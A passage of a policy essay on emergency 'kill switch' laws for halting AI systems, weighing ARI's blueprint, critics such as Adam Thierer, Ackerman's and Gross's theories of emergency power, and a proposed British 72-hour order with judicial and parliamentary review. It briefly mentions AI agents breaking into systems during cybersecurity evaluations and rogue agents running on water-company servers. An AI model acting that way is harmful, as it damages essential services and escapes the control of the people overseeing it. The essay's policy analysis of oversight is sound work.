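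Like Martijn Rasser's proposal, these deadlines put pressure on the government. Inspectors under ARI's blueprint would also have to report any imminent danger they found, so officials might already have much of their evidence. But the blueprint covers only developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so it would not cover a cloud company or a small firm running stolen weights. It also lets Congress choose the length of the fixed period, and a court would be a much weaker check if it could take two months to rule instead of a week.

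Supporters of enactment can point out that governments already stop AI models without such a law. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified, and the June order against Anthropic came with no explanation. On this view, if legislators reject a clearly defined power, officials will still have the unclear ones they already use.

### Would officials misuse it?

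Adam Thierer of R Street told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also sees a threat to the First Amendment, because AI systems carry information and speech. Similar fears helped defeat a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies, which critics thought would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

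A 72-hour deadline and review by a judge would address some of this, because a president who wanted to punish a company would have to produce evidence within days. But officials might never need to issue the order. A company that expects to lose three days' business may withdraw a model after one threatening phone call, and no judge would hear about it. The law could require officials to record every such request and send the list to a legislative committee, but this would depend on officials reporting their own threats.

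Thierer's side also has a good reply to ARI's claim about existing powers. A new statute adds to those powers unless it restricts them. A president who expected to lose in court could send another export control letter instead. Congress could address this by making the new procedure the only lawful way to halt a model in an emergency, while leaving export controls available for their ordinary purposes.

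In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot shares Thierer's doubt that a shutdown would work. The executive argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so stopping all of them because of one agent would do more damage than the agent, and would rather cut off the agent's passwords and network access. The executive also believes no shutdown power would have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, and blames them on badly configured and poorly monitored systems. This is a strong objection to closing a whole data centre, but a weaker one to a power to order that an agent's access be cut off, because somebody still has to compel a company that refuses to do it.

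### Two theories of emergency power

Constitutional lawyers had this argument about terrorism after September 2001. Bruce Ackerman of Yale, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), accepted that the executive must be able to act alone at first, for perhaps a week or two. The legislature would then have to approve the emergency by a simple majority, for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need more support, first 60 percent, then 70 and finally 80. Ministers would almost always need opposition votes to reach 80 percent.

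The renewal rules belong in the prepared text, because ministers in a crisis have little reason to add them. A rising majority would have made it much harder for Parliament to keep renewing terrorism powers out of habit. The rule suits some AI emergencies less well. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the danger may last for years, and just over a fifth of MPs could end a power that was still needed. In that case, Ackerman would have Parliament replace the emergency power with ordinary law. In Britain, a later Act could also override the rule. In 2019 the government got round a two-thirds requirement for early elections by passing a new Act with an ordinary majority.

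By contrast, Oren Gross worried in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that emergency powers, once legal, spread into ordinary law. He argued that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to act outside the law, but must then openly admit what they did. The public then decides whether to approve. Legislators might pass an act protecting the officials from punishment, or a jury might convict them. Because officials can't know the outcome in advance, they should break the law only when they are convinced they must.

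If Gross is right, legislatures should not write a standing AI power. They should prepare only a duty for officials to disclose any unlawful action they take, and perhaps a bill to ratify it afterwards, though even that bill would lead officials to expect forgiveness. His approach also has a practical problem with AI. Police could break into a data centre and cut the power without legal authority, but officials would often need the cloud company's engineers to find the right servers, and an unlawful order is no use against a company that has already refused to act without a lawful one.

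Gross's argument explains why a government might still act without a standby bill or a standing power. The June order was not an example of what he wanted, since the Commerce Department claimed to be acting within the law.

### Combining the two

A legislature could enact a narrow power for the first days and keep a standby bill for anything longer. In Britain it might work like this:

| Period | Who decides | What they can do |
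|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | A minister | Order a company to isolate or suspend a named AI system that poses a serious and immediate danger to life or essential services |
| From then until day 14 | A judge, at the minister's request | Keep the order in force or narrow it |
| After day 14 | Parliament | Pass the standby bill, revised for the incident, for up to six months |

The same statute would require companies to build and test their shutdown controls in advance. Parliament would vote on the general power before a crisis, and on the longer-lasting measures once it knew what had happened.

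In the water-company incident, the minister signs the order at 3 pm on Friday. It stops the agents on the British servers that afternoon and lasts until 3 pm on Monday. Over the weekend, government lawyers collect the evidence and ask a judge for more time. MPs then have most of two weeks to consider the standby bill, instead of the three hours they would have had on Saturday. They may not need it if the companies have removed the agents by then.

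The design could fail on the first day, because a narrow power will miss some emergencies. The power would not help with the insulin shortage, where wholesalers had to act. In such a case ministers would need the standby bill immediately, so its drafters can't assume that the standing power will already have given ministers two weeks.

It could also fail on Monday afternoon if the developer's records are abroad and investigators still don't know who controls the agents. The judge would then have to either release a system that may be dangerous or extend the order on weak evidence. The statute could allow one 72-hour extension on a lower standard of proof. It should then bar ministers from issuing a fresh order on the same facts, because otherwise they could renew a three-day power indefinitely.

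If Parliament has dissolved for an election, it can't pass the standby bill, and the order expires after two weeks even if the danger continues. Britain's rules on terrorist suspects already let a minister act by order during a dissolution, with a vote when Parliament returns. An AI law could include the same provision.

Even when Parliament is sitting, an order could lose its legal basis in the change from one law to the other. For example, the standing power might cover AI systems on British servers, while the standby bill, last revised a year later, refers to companies that "provide access" to a model. An order that was valid on day 14 might then not be covered on day 15. The bill therefore needs a clause that continues existing orders, and its owner has to check the bill's wording against the standing power at every review.

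Once ministers know they can act in the first hours, they may see little reason to spend money maintaining a bill meant for the third week of a crisis. If they do maintain it, the danger may be over by day 12, but they will have a printed bill, time set aside in Parliament and a worried public, and may pass it anyway. To make that harder, the standing power could require the judge to publish a finding by day 12 on whether the danger continues. A government with a majority could ignore the finding, but MPs would have read it before they voted.
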